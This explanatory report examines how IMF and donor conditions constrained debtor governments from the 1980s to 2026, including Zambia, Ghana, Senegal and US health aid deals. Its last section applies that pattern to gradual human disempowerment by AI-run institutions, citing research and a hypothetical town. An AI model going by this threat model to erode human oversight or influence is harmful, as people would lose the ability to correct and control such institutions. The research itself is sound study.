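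Health spending and deaths can also rise together. After a devaluation, the same health budget buys fewer imported drugs. Families with less income eat worse and may put off going to a clinic. Pan and colleagues also found fewer health workers in countries that had entered programmes, a finding relevant to a long-running debate about public wages.

Many programmes in the 1990s and 2000s set a ceiling on the government's total wage bill. Suppose the ceiling is 100, the government already spends all of it, and a donor offers 5 a year to hire nurses. If the ceiling covers all public employees, the health ministry can't hire them unless the government cuts pay or jobs elsewhere, even though the donor would pay their wages. Teachers and health workers make up a large part of the public payroll in most poor countries, so the ceilings affected them even when IMF staff were mainly worried about a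 bloated civil service.

The IMF set wage ceilings partly because donors might stop funding after three years, while nurses would still need their salaries. A government that spends nearly everything on wages also has little left for medicines or textbooks. In 2007 a working group at the Center for Global Development, an American research institute, nevertheless concluded that the Fund had overused the ceilings. The IMF agreed the same year to use them more sparingly. No study separates out the number of clinics or schools that went without staff because of the ceilings. Ministries also hired slowly for other reasons, and many nurses left for better-paid jobs abroad.

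### Poverty and who paid

The direction of the effect on poverty is clearer than its size. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques report that programmes are associated with more poverty and inequality. Fernández Salguero (2025) reviewed 53 studies of poverty, inequality, health and social spending and called the evidence profoundly mixed and often contradictory. Pan and colleagues found that most earlier studies on health pointed to harm, including 15 of the 18 qualitative case studies they reviewed.

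Studies of reforms again find better results than studies of programmes. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity, a group that campaigns for free markets, quotes a summary of work by Callais and Young (2023), who re-examined Grier and Grier's 49 reforms separately for each tenth of the income distribution. Incomes rose in all ten, with some of the largest gains at the bottom. This counters the claim that only the rich benefit from such reforms, at least when the reforms last. The result does not apply to people whose government cut the bread subsidy but never finished the other reforms.

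Governments also had some control over who bore the burden of adjustment. In *IMF Lending*, Abouharb and Reinsberg (2023) used surveys from three world regions and a global survey to show that, in countries under IMF programmes, opposition supporters were more likely than government supporters to say the programme had made their lives harder. Abouharb and Reinsberg argue that governments shield their own voters and put the burden on their opponents' supporters. The surveys probably overstate the difference, because people who dislike a government may also be quicker to complain about its policies. But if the argument is even partly right, two countries with identical conditions could treat their poor very differently.

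### Good policies and the right to choose them

Even if the most favourable studies are right and the reforms made people richer, the citizens of a debtor state could still object that nobody had asked them. A doctor who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. Voters also sometimes freely choose policies that make them poorer. Grier and Grier's results therefore cannot justify a lender's control over policy, and Pan and colleagues' results would be just as troubling if every country had voted for its programme.

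*The role of IMF programs in aligning national economic policy*, an article in the *Socio-Economic Review* by Rodwan Abouharb, David Cingranelli and Bernhard Reinsberg, measured the gap between the economic policies people wanted and the ones they had in 75 countries from 1990 to 2016. The data on preferences came from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, and the data on policies came from an index of economic freedom, according to the University of Glasgow's *IMF loans lead to economic harmony in autocracies, but not in democracies* (2026).

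IMF programmes moved policy towards freer markets in both democracies and autocracies. This took policy further from what citizens wanted in democracies and closer to it in autocracies. On an invented scale from 0 (full state control) to 10 (a free market), a democracy whose citizens want a 6 might already have a 6, so a programme that moves policy to 7 creates a one-point gap. In an autocracy whose citizens also want a 6 but whose rulers set policy at 4, the same one-point move cuts the gap from two points to one.

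The method has to place survey answers and an expert index on a common scale, and people in an autocracy may not tell an interviewer what they think. The results are also associations, and countries that borrow may differ in other ways from those that don't. Still, the results fit what is known about the reforms. Cingranelli told Binghamton University that programmes may mean ending bread subsidies and public jobs or privatising water systems, which voters rarely like. In an autocracy, state control often enriches the ruler's friends, and ordinary people have less to lose when it ends.

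Reinsberg concludes that the IMF can act as a "Good Samaritan" in autocracies by helping to bring in policies that citizens already support. This counts against the assumption that outside control always works against the public. But neither the IMF nor their rulers consulted those citizens. The IMF's policies moved towards their wishes because it favours freer markets almost everywhere and these citizens happened to want them. If they had changed their minds, neither the IMF nor their government would have had to change policy.

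Having a say also affects the results, because people who live under a policy notice early when it is failing, and officials they can vote out have a reason to listen. This argument has limits, because governments that answered to no lender had also kept overvalued currencies and failing state companies for years, though many of them did not answer to voters either.

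## How borrowers regained control, and how some lost it again

From the late 1990s to the early 2010s, many indebted governments regained much of their control over policy. Lenders changed their procedures and cancelled old debts, and higher export prices later attracted new lenders who set fewer policy conditions. Zambia, which had returned to the IMF after a failed break in 1987, benefited from all these changes but still defaulted in 2020.

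### Poverty strategies written by the borrowers

In September 1999 the IMF and the World Bank decided that a poor country seeking cheap loans or debt relief must first produce a Poverty Reduction Strategy Paper. The government was to write this plan itself after consulting its citizens, and the lenders would fit their loans to it. The lenders had two decades of evidence that governments rarely carried out reforms they did not want.

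Uganda is the best evidence that this returned some choice. Its government wrote a poverty plan in 1997, two years before the lenders required one, and the lenders accepted it. President Yoweri Museveni had promised free primary schooling in the 1996 election, and enrolment rose from about 3 million to more than 5 million in a year. Shortly before the 2001 election, he abolished the public clinic fees that the World Bank had promoted across Africa since the late 1980s. Donors went along with both decisions and helped pay for them.

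But the lenders' boards had to endorse each strategy before releasing the money, so officials had good reason to write what the lenders would approve. In 2003, Frances Stewart and Michael Wang compared the early strategies and found no fundamental departure from the lenders' earlier advice. A year later, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reported that public consultation had seldom covered deficit and inflation targets. Citizens could discuss whether to build schools or clinics, but the finance ministry still settled total spending with the IMF.

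The British political scientist Graham Harrison argued in *The World Bank and Africa* (2004) that donors' influence in Uganda and Tanzania had moved inside the state, so it made more sense to see them as part of it than as a force pressing on it from outside. Donors paid more of their aid straight into the governments' budgets and in return joined the working groups that reviewed ministries' spending plans. They also paid for training and equipment in the finance ministries, whose senior officials often shared their economic views. Harrison called this "post-conditionality", because lenders had little need to threaten officials who already wanted the reforms.

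In *Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers: Now Who Calls the Shots?* (2005), Alastair Fraser similarly argued that consultation drew charities and pressure groups into monitoring an agreed plan, which left them less inclined to oppose it.

These arguments are hard to test because almost any behaviour can fit them. A minister who resists a donor is taken to show outside pressure, and one who agrees is taken to have absorbed it. Ugandan officials also had their own reasons to fear deficits, since inflation had passed 200 percent in the late 1980s. Cases where a government departed from the donors' views are more informative. Uganda's free clinics are a weak test because many donors wanted to spend more on the poor anyway.

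In 2003 Ghana's parliament raised import duties on poultry and rice to protect local farmers. The government had its own poverty strategy by then, but it suspended the increase within months, after talks with the IMF. Ghana had gained some choice over how to spend aid, but much less over trade policy.

### Debt relief and the Jubilee campaign

In 1996 the IMF and the World Bank launched the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries scheme to reduce countries' debts to levels they could pay. After 1999 a country generally qualified if its debts still exceeded 150 percent of a year's exports once creditors had given their usual relief. The scheme counted debts at present value, meaning what the future payments are worth today, so a loan at very low interest counted for less than its face value.

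Suppose a country exports $1 billion a year and has debts with a present value of $3 billion. The target is $1.5 billion, so each creditor has to give up half of its claim.

Relief came in two steps. At the "decision point", a government with an IMF programme on track and at least a draft poverty strategy learned how much relief it would get, and creditors began to reduce its payments. At the "completion point", they cancelled the debt for good. To reach the completion point, the government had to stay on track with the IMF, follow its poverty strategy for at least a year and complete a list of reforms called triggers. Many triggers concerned schools and clinics, but some resembled the conditions of structural adjustment.

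Debt relief was the lenders' largest gift to Zambia, and it gave them more influence over the country than most of their loans had. One condition was that Zambia privatise its largest state-owned bank. In December 2002 parliament passed a motion against the sale, and the IMF warned that Zambia could lose about $1 billion in debt relief. The government went ahead with the privatisation, reached the completion point for debt relief in April 2005 and later sold 49 percent of the bank to investors led by the Dutch bank Rabobank.

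The rich countries went further in 2005, and the IMF, the World Bank and the African Development Bank agreed to cancel most of what countries that completed the scheme still owed them. Zambia's foreign debt fell from about $7 billion to less than $1 billion. The World Bank counted more than $100 billion in relief from the two rounds together, for 37 countries, 31 of them in Africa. The borrowers would never have repaid some of that money, so the fall in their payments is a better measure of what they gained. The IMF put that fall at about 1.5 percent of GDP a year between 2001 and 2015.

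Much of the pressure for the more generous terms came from Jubilee 2000, a campaign by churches, charities and trade unions that began in Britain. Its name refers to the biblical year in which creditors forgave debts. In May 1998 about 70,000 supporters formed a human chain around a summit in Birmingham, and the campaign collected about 24 million signatures in all. In June 1999 the leaders of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, lowered the threshold from 200 to 250 percent to 150 percent, which roughly doubled the planned relief.

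Joshua Busby's *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry* (2007) describes how religious appeals won over American conservatives whose support was needed for Congress to fund the American share of debt relief. That share cost less than it appeared to, because the US government expected little repayment and valued the loans at a small fraction of their face value. The campaign's influence is easier to believe because it had to overcome indifference more than expense. The campaign did not remove the conditions attached to relief, although its partners in poorer countries, organised as Jubilee South, had demanded unconditional cancellation.

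Debt relief gave a government more freedom once the process was over, because without large old debts it had less to lose by refusing a new programme. In 2008 Zambia used this freedom to impose much higher taxes on foreign mining companies, including a windfall tax, overriding agreements from the privatisations of the 1990s. It dropped the windfall tax the next year, after copper prices collapsed and the companies objected.

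### Higher prices, bond markets and Chinese loans

The average price of copper nearly quadrupled between 2003 and 2006, and the prices of oil and many other commodities also rose. Governments that earned more dollars needed to borrow less from the IMF. Brazil repaid its IMF loans early, in December 2005, and Argentina followed within weeks. By the spring of 2008, countries owed about SDR 6 billion to the IMF's general account, down from about 70 billion in 2003.

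South Korea, which had nearly run out of dollars in 1997, built up reserves of more than $260 billion by the end of 2007. Reserves this large are expensive, because a country earns little on them and could have spent the money at home. But they give the country a better alternative to accepting a lender's terms, even before loan talks begin.

Bond investors did not ask for a Letter of Intent. Ghana sold its first international bond in 2007. Zambia sold $750 million of bonds in September 2012 at about 5.6 percent, received orders for more than ten times that amount, and had borrowed $3 billion through bonds by 2015. Investors charged higher interest when they doubted they would be repaid. Bonds also usually fall due in large lumps, so the government has to borrow again at the market rate at that time. Copper prices fell after 2011, Zambia's borrowing rates rose, and it missed a payment in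 November 2020. By the time the IMF approved a $1.3 billion loan in 2022, the government had removed its fuel subsidies.

Chinese loans gave governments another alternative to the IMF. After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the IMF wanted the government to account for its oil revenue. In 2004 China's Export-Import Bank offered $2 billion, to be repaid from oil sales, and Angola let its talks with the IMF lapse. The government gained more freedom to set its own policies, but it used some of that freedom to keep its oil accounts from Angolans as well as the IMF. In 2009, after the price of oil crashed, it took a $1.4 billion IMF loan.

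Diego Hernandez tested whether Chinese money also changed the conditions other lenders set. His 2017 study of African countries from 1980 to 2013 found that World Bank loans carried about 15 percent fewer conditions for each 1 percent increase in Chinese aid. The bargaining model predicts fewer conditions, but this rate cannot hold over any wide range, because doubling Chinese aid would then remove practically every condition.

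The older lenders could still limit the use of Chinese money. In 2008 the Democratic Republic of Congo agreed to a deal worth about $9 billion in which Chinese companies would build roads and mines in return for minerals. The IMF objected that the state's guarantees could create large new debts just as creditors were preparing to cancel the old ones. Congo reduced the deal to about $6 billion in 2009 and received debt relief the next year.

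Chinese lenders also set conditions. For *How China Lends* (2021), Anna Gelpern and colleagues read 100 of their contracts with 24 countries. Nearly three-quarters required the borrower to keep the debt out of Paris Club negotiations, and many let the lender demand early repayment if the borrower adopted policies that harmed the lender's interests. A government can still set its own tariffs and taxes under such terms while it can pay, but they make debt relief harder to get if it defaults. Chinese lending to African borrowers also fell, from almost $29 billion in commitments in 2016 to less than $5 billion in 2023, by Boston University's figures.

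### Why some governments bargained better

Money does not explain all the differences between borrowers. *The Politics of Aid* (2009), edited by Lindsay Whitfield, compares how eight African governments dealt with donors. Whitfield points out that "ownership" can mean a government's control over its policies or merely its commitment to policies that donors prefer. In the first sense, Botswana had the most ownership and Ethiopia also did well, while Ghana, Mali, Mozambique, Tanzania and Zambia had much less.

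At independence in 1966, Botswana was very poor and relied on Britain for a large part of its budget. It put finance and planning in one ministry and allowed other ministries to accept aid only for projects in the national plan. Officials turned down projects the country could not afford to run later. Foreign experts worked in ordinary government posts, under Botswana's own managers. Diamonds later made it much easier to refuse donors, but the government had set up this system before most of the diamond money arrived.

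Ethiopia had no comparable wealth. Its ruling party had won a civil war in 1991 and had firm economic ideas, including state ownership of land and a ban on foreign banks. In 1997 the IMF suspended its lending after disputes over the banks and over Ethiopia's early repayment of an American loan for aircraft. Joseph Stiglitz, then chief economist of the World Bank, took Ethiopia's side. According to his *Globalization and Its Discontents* (2002), the Bank kept lending, and the IMF later resumed its programme while Ethiopia still barred foreign banks. Most governments that broke with the IMF could not count on support from the World Bank.

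According to the book's chapter by Whitfield and Emily Jones, Ghana's ministries usually dealt with donors separately and accepted most of what the donors offered. The ministries avoided open disagreement and hoped to adjust or delay the parts they disliked. This kept the aid coming but made it hard to defend a national plan, as also happened in Mozambique.

Ethiopia's government kept control of policy partly through good administration, but also because Western governments valued it as an ally in an unstable region. Its negotiators also spoke for a government that tolerated little opposition at home, and citizens had little control over it. After security forces killed nearly 200 people in protests over the disputed 2005 election, donors stopped paying aid into the central budget, but they soon sent much of it through a new programme for basic services.

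Ethiopia's control over its policies did not last. It ran short of dollars, missed a bond payment in December 2023 and let its currency float in July 2024, as the IMF approved a $3.4 billion loan. In December 2024 its parliament opened banking to foreigners. Ethiopia's leaders had announced plans to liberalise the economy several years earlier, so the IMF did not simply force the change on them. Still, the government had resisted devaluation for years and gave way when its reserves were nearly gone.

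### Senegal and Guinea in 2026

Christian Aid counted 86 countries in debt to the IMF in October 2025, but many of them had taken emergency loans during the pandemic that came with few policy conditions, so fewer than 86 were following a full programme. Ghana stopped paying most of its foreign debt in December 2022 and then followed a full programme. It received the last $371 million of a $3 billion loan in July 2026, with a waiver for one missed target, as Xinhua's *IMF board approves final 371-mln-USD disbursement for Ghana after economic reform review* (2026) reports.

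Senegal, one of the first countries to take a structural adjustment loan, was by then negotiating again. A new government had discovered that its predecessor had hidden billions of dollars of debt, and the IMF froze a $1.8 billion programme. Reuters' *Senegal agrees to restore 'debt sustainability' in return for IMF programme* (2026) cites IMF figures that put debt at 132 percent of GDP at the end of 2024. The Republic of Senegal's *First presentation under the IMF’s Good Offices* (2026) gives 112 percent. Most of the difference comes from a revision that raised measured GDP by about 20 percent (132 divided by 1.2 is 110) without changing how much the government owed.

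Senegal managed without IMF money for a year. Its gross borrowing on the regional market rose from 5.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 15.9 percent in 2025, although part of this only replaced older debt. The government cut the deficit from 11.7 to 5.4 percent of GDP in 2025, before it had a new IMF agreement. A country that stays out of an IMF programme may still have to make large cuts because nobody will finance its deficit, but it can choose them with less interference.

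Ousmane Sonko, then Senegal's prime minister, said in November 2025 that an IMF-led restructuring would be a disgrace for the country. President Bassirou Diomaye Faye dismissed him in May 2026, and Sonko became president of the National Assembly. On September 1 the government and IMF staff agreed on a three-year loan of about $2.2 billion. The programme included lower energy subsidies, restraint on public wages, reforms to the power sector and a minimum level of social spending from 2027. Senegal also asked its creditors to ease its debts. According to allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026), the new prime minister, Ahmadou Al Aminou Lo, called this "reprofiling" and denied that it was a restructuring, but told deputies that the government had been obliged to do it.

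On November 12 the IMF's spokesperson, Julie Kozack, said the board would approve Senegal's loan only if the budget was in line with the September agreement (Camara, 2026, *Prêt de 2,2 milliards de dollars*). Senegal also had to finish correcting the misreporting of its debt and obtain financing assurances from its partners. Six days later the Assembly rejected the revenue and debt part of the 2027 budget by 126 votes to 18, which ended consideration of the rest, according to allAfrica. It was the second budget bill deputies had defeated.

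Senegal's parliament rejected a budget on which an IMF loan depended, which Pakistan's parliament had not done five months earlier. Guy Marius Sagna, a deputy, called the budget a "deal between Diomaye and the IMF" that protected creditors and made citizens pay most of the cost, Bassene (2026) reports for the news site PressAfrik. Sonko's party, which has the majority, objected instead that the figures were inconsistent and insincere. Its quarrel with the president probably mattered too. The vote blocked the government's plan but did not provide the money for another one.

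Guinea's talks went more smoothly. On November 23 the IMF's board approved 38-month arrangements worth SDR 310.59 million, or a little over $400 million. Africa Guinee's *Accord de 417 millions $ avec la Guinée* reports that Guinea could draw SDR 47.19 million at once and the rest in six equal instalments after half-yearly reviews. That makes each instalment about SDR 44 million. Bo Li, an IMF deputy managing director, recommended that Guinea gradually end its fuel and electricity subsidies. Holding down fuel prices was costing about 10 percent of expected tax revenue.

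Four days later the IMF's representative in Guinea, Nérée Noumon, said that "nothing has been imposed on the Guinean authorities", according to Africa Guinee's *Accord de 425 millions de dollars* (in French). He said the board had asked for a strategy for reducing subsidies, not for the reduction itself. The government would reduce them when it was ready, but would first have to consult people and find ways to protect the poor. Noumon also defended the policy on the grounds that the richest fifth of households received more than 80 percent of the benefit.

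His claim plausibly describes the formal terms. A request for a strategy leaves Guinea more room than a fixed date for raising prices would, and Guinea could expect better alternatives than most borrowers because it has a huge new iron ore mine at Simandou. But an IMF official has an obvious reason to say the IMF imposed nothing, and its staff will return every six months, before each payment. The claim will be easier to judge if Guinea keeps its subsidies for a year or two and the IMF's board has to decide whether to keep paying.

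At the IMF's annual meetings in October, its deputy head of research, Petya Koeva Brooks, had been blunter about vulnerable countries in general. She said they had "no other choice" but to improve their budgets by cutting spending or raising revenue, according to Geo News' *'Two bad options': Rights groups decry IMF austerity demand* (2026).

### The aid cuts of 2025 and the health agreements

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a pause in American foreign aid. By March the administration had cancelled 83 percent of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, and in July it closed the agency. Recipients could not regain the money by complying with aid conditions, because the cuts were not a response to violations.

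The United States had paid for health workers, medicines and laboratories directly, often outside the recipient government's budget. UNAIDS, the United Nations agency for HIV, reported that the cuts affected more than 30,000 health staff in Mozambique. In Nigeria, the number of people starting preventive HIV drugs each month fell from about 40,000 to 6,000. The United States also stopped funding the household surveys that many governments relied on for figures on child deaths and vaccination. A 2025 study in *The Lancet* projected that the cuts could cause 14 million additional deaths by 2030, but it assumed the cuts would last, and later agreements restored some of the money.

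These agreements belong to the America First Global Health Strategy of September 2025, under which the United States deals directly with governments and plans to hand the programmes over to them. It has signed agreements with more than 30 countries since December 2025, worth $20 billion in total, according to *World Insights* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026). That article is from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which has an interest in making American aid look bad. Some of the outcomes it reports appear below, with sums from *America First, Africa Last?* (Sekalala, Lake and colleagues, 2026).

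| Country | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Kenya | Signed in December 2025, for $1.6–2.5 billion |
| Rwanda | Signed soon afterwards, for $228 million |
| Uganda | Signed in December 2025, for $2.3 billion |
| Zimbabwe | Withdrew in February 2026, calling the terms "asymmetrical" |
| Ghana | Refused in April 2026 over access to data |
| Zambia | Shelved the deal in May 2026, after Washington tied it to a minerals pact |

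The totals can include the recipient's own money. The higher figure in the table includes $1.6 billion from the United States and about $850 million that Kenya is to contribute, which is about a third of the total.

The most disputed terms concern data. Sekalala and colleagues report that the agreements give American agencies access to digital health systems and outbreak databases, and let them audit a sample of clinics. The US government says it needs early warning of epidemics and a way to check its spending. Both aims are reasonable, but the terms it offered Ghana went much further. They would have lasted five years but required 25 years of health records, and Ghana's data protection chief said that ten American entities could have used the data without further approval from Ghana.

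Uganda had less room to refuse. Refusing would probably have cost it more than $1 billion in funding for treating HIV, malaria and other diseases, according to *Digital Colonialism*, an investigation by Lerner and Barry-Jester (2026) for the American news organisation ProPublica. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, told them that a country would be exploited if it took the deal and would die if it refused. Lerner and Barry-Jester contrast the new terms with the "few strings" on earlier USAID money. The contrast broadly holds for demands for data and minerals, but earlier American health aid had its own conditions, such as limits on what recipients could say or do about abortion.

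The order of events also matters for judging consent. Krasner's test compares a deal with what the weaker side would otherwise have had. The agreements made Uganda better off than it was in the months after the cuts, but compared with 2024, they offered to restore some of what the United States had just taken away, on new terms. In *Unvarnished colonialism*, Jaspal, Rahman-Shepherd and colleagues (2026) accuse Washington of exploiting the funding gap. A donor has no general duty to go on giving, but stopping treatment programmes without notice leaves a government little time to find other money before it has to respond to an offer.

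*From Accra to America* (2026) credits the new approach with addressing weaknesses in the old model, by paying for frontline health workers and supplies and by making governments harder to ignore. Donors had bypassed African ministries for decades, and agreements with the ministries could reverse some of the damage from separate project units. But *Assessing Transition Readiness* (Ratevosian, Castillo and Collins, 2026) reviewed 28 of the agreements and warned of funding gaps and weaker community services. Governments must also meet performance benchmarks to keep the money, according to *The Trump presidency* (2025), and the United States aims to end bilateral health aid to most recipients within several years.

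Parliaments and voters have trouble judging the bargain because they often cannot read its terms. *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) describes secret terms and large sums that Congress had approved but the administration had not spent. Kenyans challenged their country's agreement in court within weeks of its signing, and the High Court suspended it. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026, with a final ruling due at the end of October.

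Refusing one donor in 2026 could still be costly, but the IMF paid the final instalment of Ghana's programme three months after Ghana refused the health agreement. By contrast, when Zambia broke with the IMF in 1987, the World Bank and several governments also withdrew their money.

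## How AI-run institutions could set terms for people who keep their rights

Debtor governments gave up choices that were legally theirs because they needed money that only a few lenders would supply. Some researchers think ordinary people could end up in a similar position, because the AI-run institutions they depended on would have less and less reason to do what people wanted.

### Why institutions serve people

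*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. The title refers to people losing influence over society through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without a takeover. Governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because of what people do deliberately, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a larger reason may be that institutions cannot run without people. This is easy to overlook because every state and economy so far has needed them.

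A firm needs workers, and it needs customers with wages to spend. Pay for labour has been about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that wanted skilled workers and willing armies had a reason to build schools and widen the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order.

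AI could remove that need. A government could live on taxes from AI firms' profits, use AI systems to process claims and draft laws, and keep order with automated surveillance and drones. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sums to do, and AI may come to do both. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power, because each firm or ministry hands over work when AI is cheaper or faster, and those that hold back fall behind.

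Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome "relative disempowerment". People stay rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, but stop directing the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 and households direct 70 of it through their spending. AI raises output to 1,000, and household spending doubles to 140. Everyone can buy twice as much, but the share of the economy that households direct falls from 70 percent to 14 percent. Most of the rest goes to data centres, power plants and other things AI-run firms order. A single household directs almost nothing today, so few people would notice the change in their own lives. In the harsher outcome, "absolute disempowerment", AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

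A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. A universal basic income would keep people fed, but if they lived on it, they would have to keep the government willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the state would then have economic leverage over its people, much as donors had leverage over governments that relied on their aid.

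Retired people complicate this argument. They do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, in large part because they vote. Votes seem to give people some power even when their work and military service aren't needed. But pensioners also have allies whom the economy still needs, because today's workers expect to retire and have parents to support. No democracy has yet had an economy that needed almost none of its people.

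### Formal authority and real influence

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how people could keep their formal authority but lose their influence. In its scenario, set in about 2049, AI systems choose which problems governments attend to, and they favour visible crises over slow ones. Officials come to see human deliberation as a delay and skip it more often. Each time they skip it, fewer people remain who know how to deliberate, and once skill falls below a certain level, rebuilding it would cost more than any institution will pay. Elections still take place and representatives still approve budgets, but they approve what the AI systems recommend.

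In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach that level in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people have procedures for contesting decisions. These numbers come from equations, not data on any real government, so they show only that the mechanism is internally consistent. The mechanism resembles what happened in some aid-dependent ministries, where donors' experts did the planning and local officials got less practice at it.

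Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation and any realistic means of restoring it. They note that people could suffer this while alive and prosperous. Delegating work to an AI system does not by itself prove disempowerment, because people may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the rules it works under. It is therefore useful to ask of any transfer of work to AI whether people could take the work back.

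By this standard, the debtor states' loss was serious but not permanent. Zambia regained much of the control over its policies after debt relief, used it to tax mining companies, and later lost a good deal of it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual scenarios, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption. Progress up to late 2026 is consistent with that assumption. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho describes a related tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AI concentrates the world economy in few hands and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho thinks AI might equally bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

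### The comparison with oil states

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, get much of their money from a resource such as oil. They don't need most of their people to earn this income, and they depend less on taxing what their citizens produce. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could put many more governments, and firms as well, in this position. A ruler who lives on oil has little financial reason to build better schools, because they don't increase oil production. A government that lived on the profits of AI firms would have just as little financial reason to build them.

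Drago and Laine expect AI's effect to be stronger than oil's. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and its oil will eventually run out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Advanced AI might do the work of the ministries and army too, and it would not run out.

Oil states differ widely, however, in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in both countries one autocrat ruled for decades. Child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences largely by the threat of revolt, which pushed some rulers to win support by providing public services. Drago and Laine doubt that this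 threat would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Norway is the hopeful case. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its public investment fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Rich democracies would have institutions more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's when advanced AI arrives. But oil supplies only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, so the government still depends on productive citizens for most of its money. Norway shows that good institutions can handle a large windfall, but it never faced the situation that worries Drago and Laine, in which the state hardly needs its citizens.

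Researchers also disagree about how oil affects politics. Most published studies find that it weakens democracy, but some credible ones find no effect or an effect only in certain periods or places, and a few find that it strengthens democracy.

Oil income may explain why a government stops listening to its citizens, but an oil state has no lender reviewing its budget. The structural adjustment of debtor states shows how an outside institution can set terms for those who keep the legal right to decide.

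### Earlier comparisons with structural adjustment

*The Colonial Pattern* (2026), by Oybek Khodjaev, compares the rules for AI with the conditions foreign lenders set in Uzbekistan. In the late 1990s Khodjaev worked at the bank that financed the country's cotton farming, where the lenders arrived with timetables for privatisation and for freeing prices. Khodjaev argues that a few rich countries now write the rules for AI in the same way, while the rest bear much of the cost of complying and gain access to markets or technology if they do. Khodjaev remembers the lenders' officials as capable and sincere, and thinks the problem was that the people who had to live under the rules had no part in writing them.

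The comparison to loan conditions fits some rules better than others. The European Union's AI law, one of Khodjaev's main examples, is closer to a product standard. It controls what companies may sell in Europe, but other governments do not have to adopt it, and the Union is not withholding a loan from those that don't.

Khodjaev writes about states. No published work appears to extend the comparison to people living under AI-run institutions, so the parallel below is this report's own. It has four steps: the weaker party has a need that only the stronger party can meet, the stronger party attaches terms to meeting it, refusing those terms comes to harm the weaker party, and the weaker party loses skills through disuse.

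### A town with three AI-run suppliers

In a hypothetical town of 20,000 people, nine elected councillors control a budget of $40 million a year. The town borrows money, buys insurance and pays a contractor to run its water, waste collection and roads. AI systems make the important decisions at the lender, the insurer and the contractor, and each of these suppliers has requirements for the town.

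| Supplier | What the town gets | What the supplier requires | Cost, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | New loans when old ones fall due | Payments of 6, a contribution of 2 to a cash reserve, and full insurance | 8 |
| Insurer | Cover for floods, buildings and lawsuits | A premium of 3, and 4 spent on repairs that it selects | 7 |
| Contractor | Water, waste collection and roads | A fee of 17, insured sites, and use of its own record-keeping software | 17 |

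The councillors can legally spend the whole $40 million as they like, but after meeting the requirements they have $8 million left for the library, the parks, the buses and everything else.

The insurer's requirements may all be sensible, and any drainage repairs it selects may prevent a flood. A town can also lose control of its budget without AI, so the case for worrying about AI has to rest on something AI would add. In 1975, New York City could no longer find lenders to renew its debts, and the state set up a board with power over the city's spending.

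### Needs that only an AI-run institution can meet

Ten years earlier, the town borrowed from a bank with an office on the main street. The loan officers lived there and their children went to the local school, so they had personal reasons to care whether the school stayed open. The bank closed because AI-run lenders offered cheaper loans. The town gained from the lower interest rate, but its new lender has no staff there and would lose very little if the town declined. This is a small example of the change Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people still need an institution that no longer needs them.

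As of late 2026, the best evidence of such dependence concerns governments. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) describes their growing reliance on a few firms and countries for AI. An essay in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, warns that a nation could become "sovereign in name but dependent in practice". Jackson said much the same of new states in the 1980s. The essay describes this as a risk, however, and doesn't identify a country that has reached that point.

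The transfer of work from people to AI is easiest to see inside an AI company. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026; the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from general instructions and a person only supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

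According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result. Because Anthropic used Claude to measure Claude, the figures may be too high or too low. But generous grading would inflate the figures for both months, so it cannot easily explain so large a rise between them.

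Claude also got better at deciding what to do next. In an internal test of difficult moments in real research, it matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

AI probably takes over work fastest at AI companies, because their staff know the tools and do much of their work on computers. These figures therefore do not show that a town or a household already needs AI. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, but most could still write the letter themselves or ask someone else. They would be more like debtors if they lost those alternatives, as the town lost its bank.

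### Terms attached to the service

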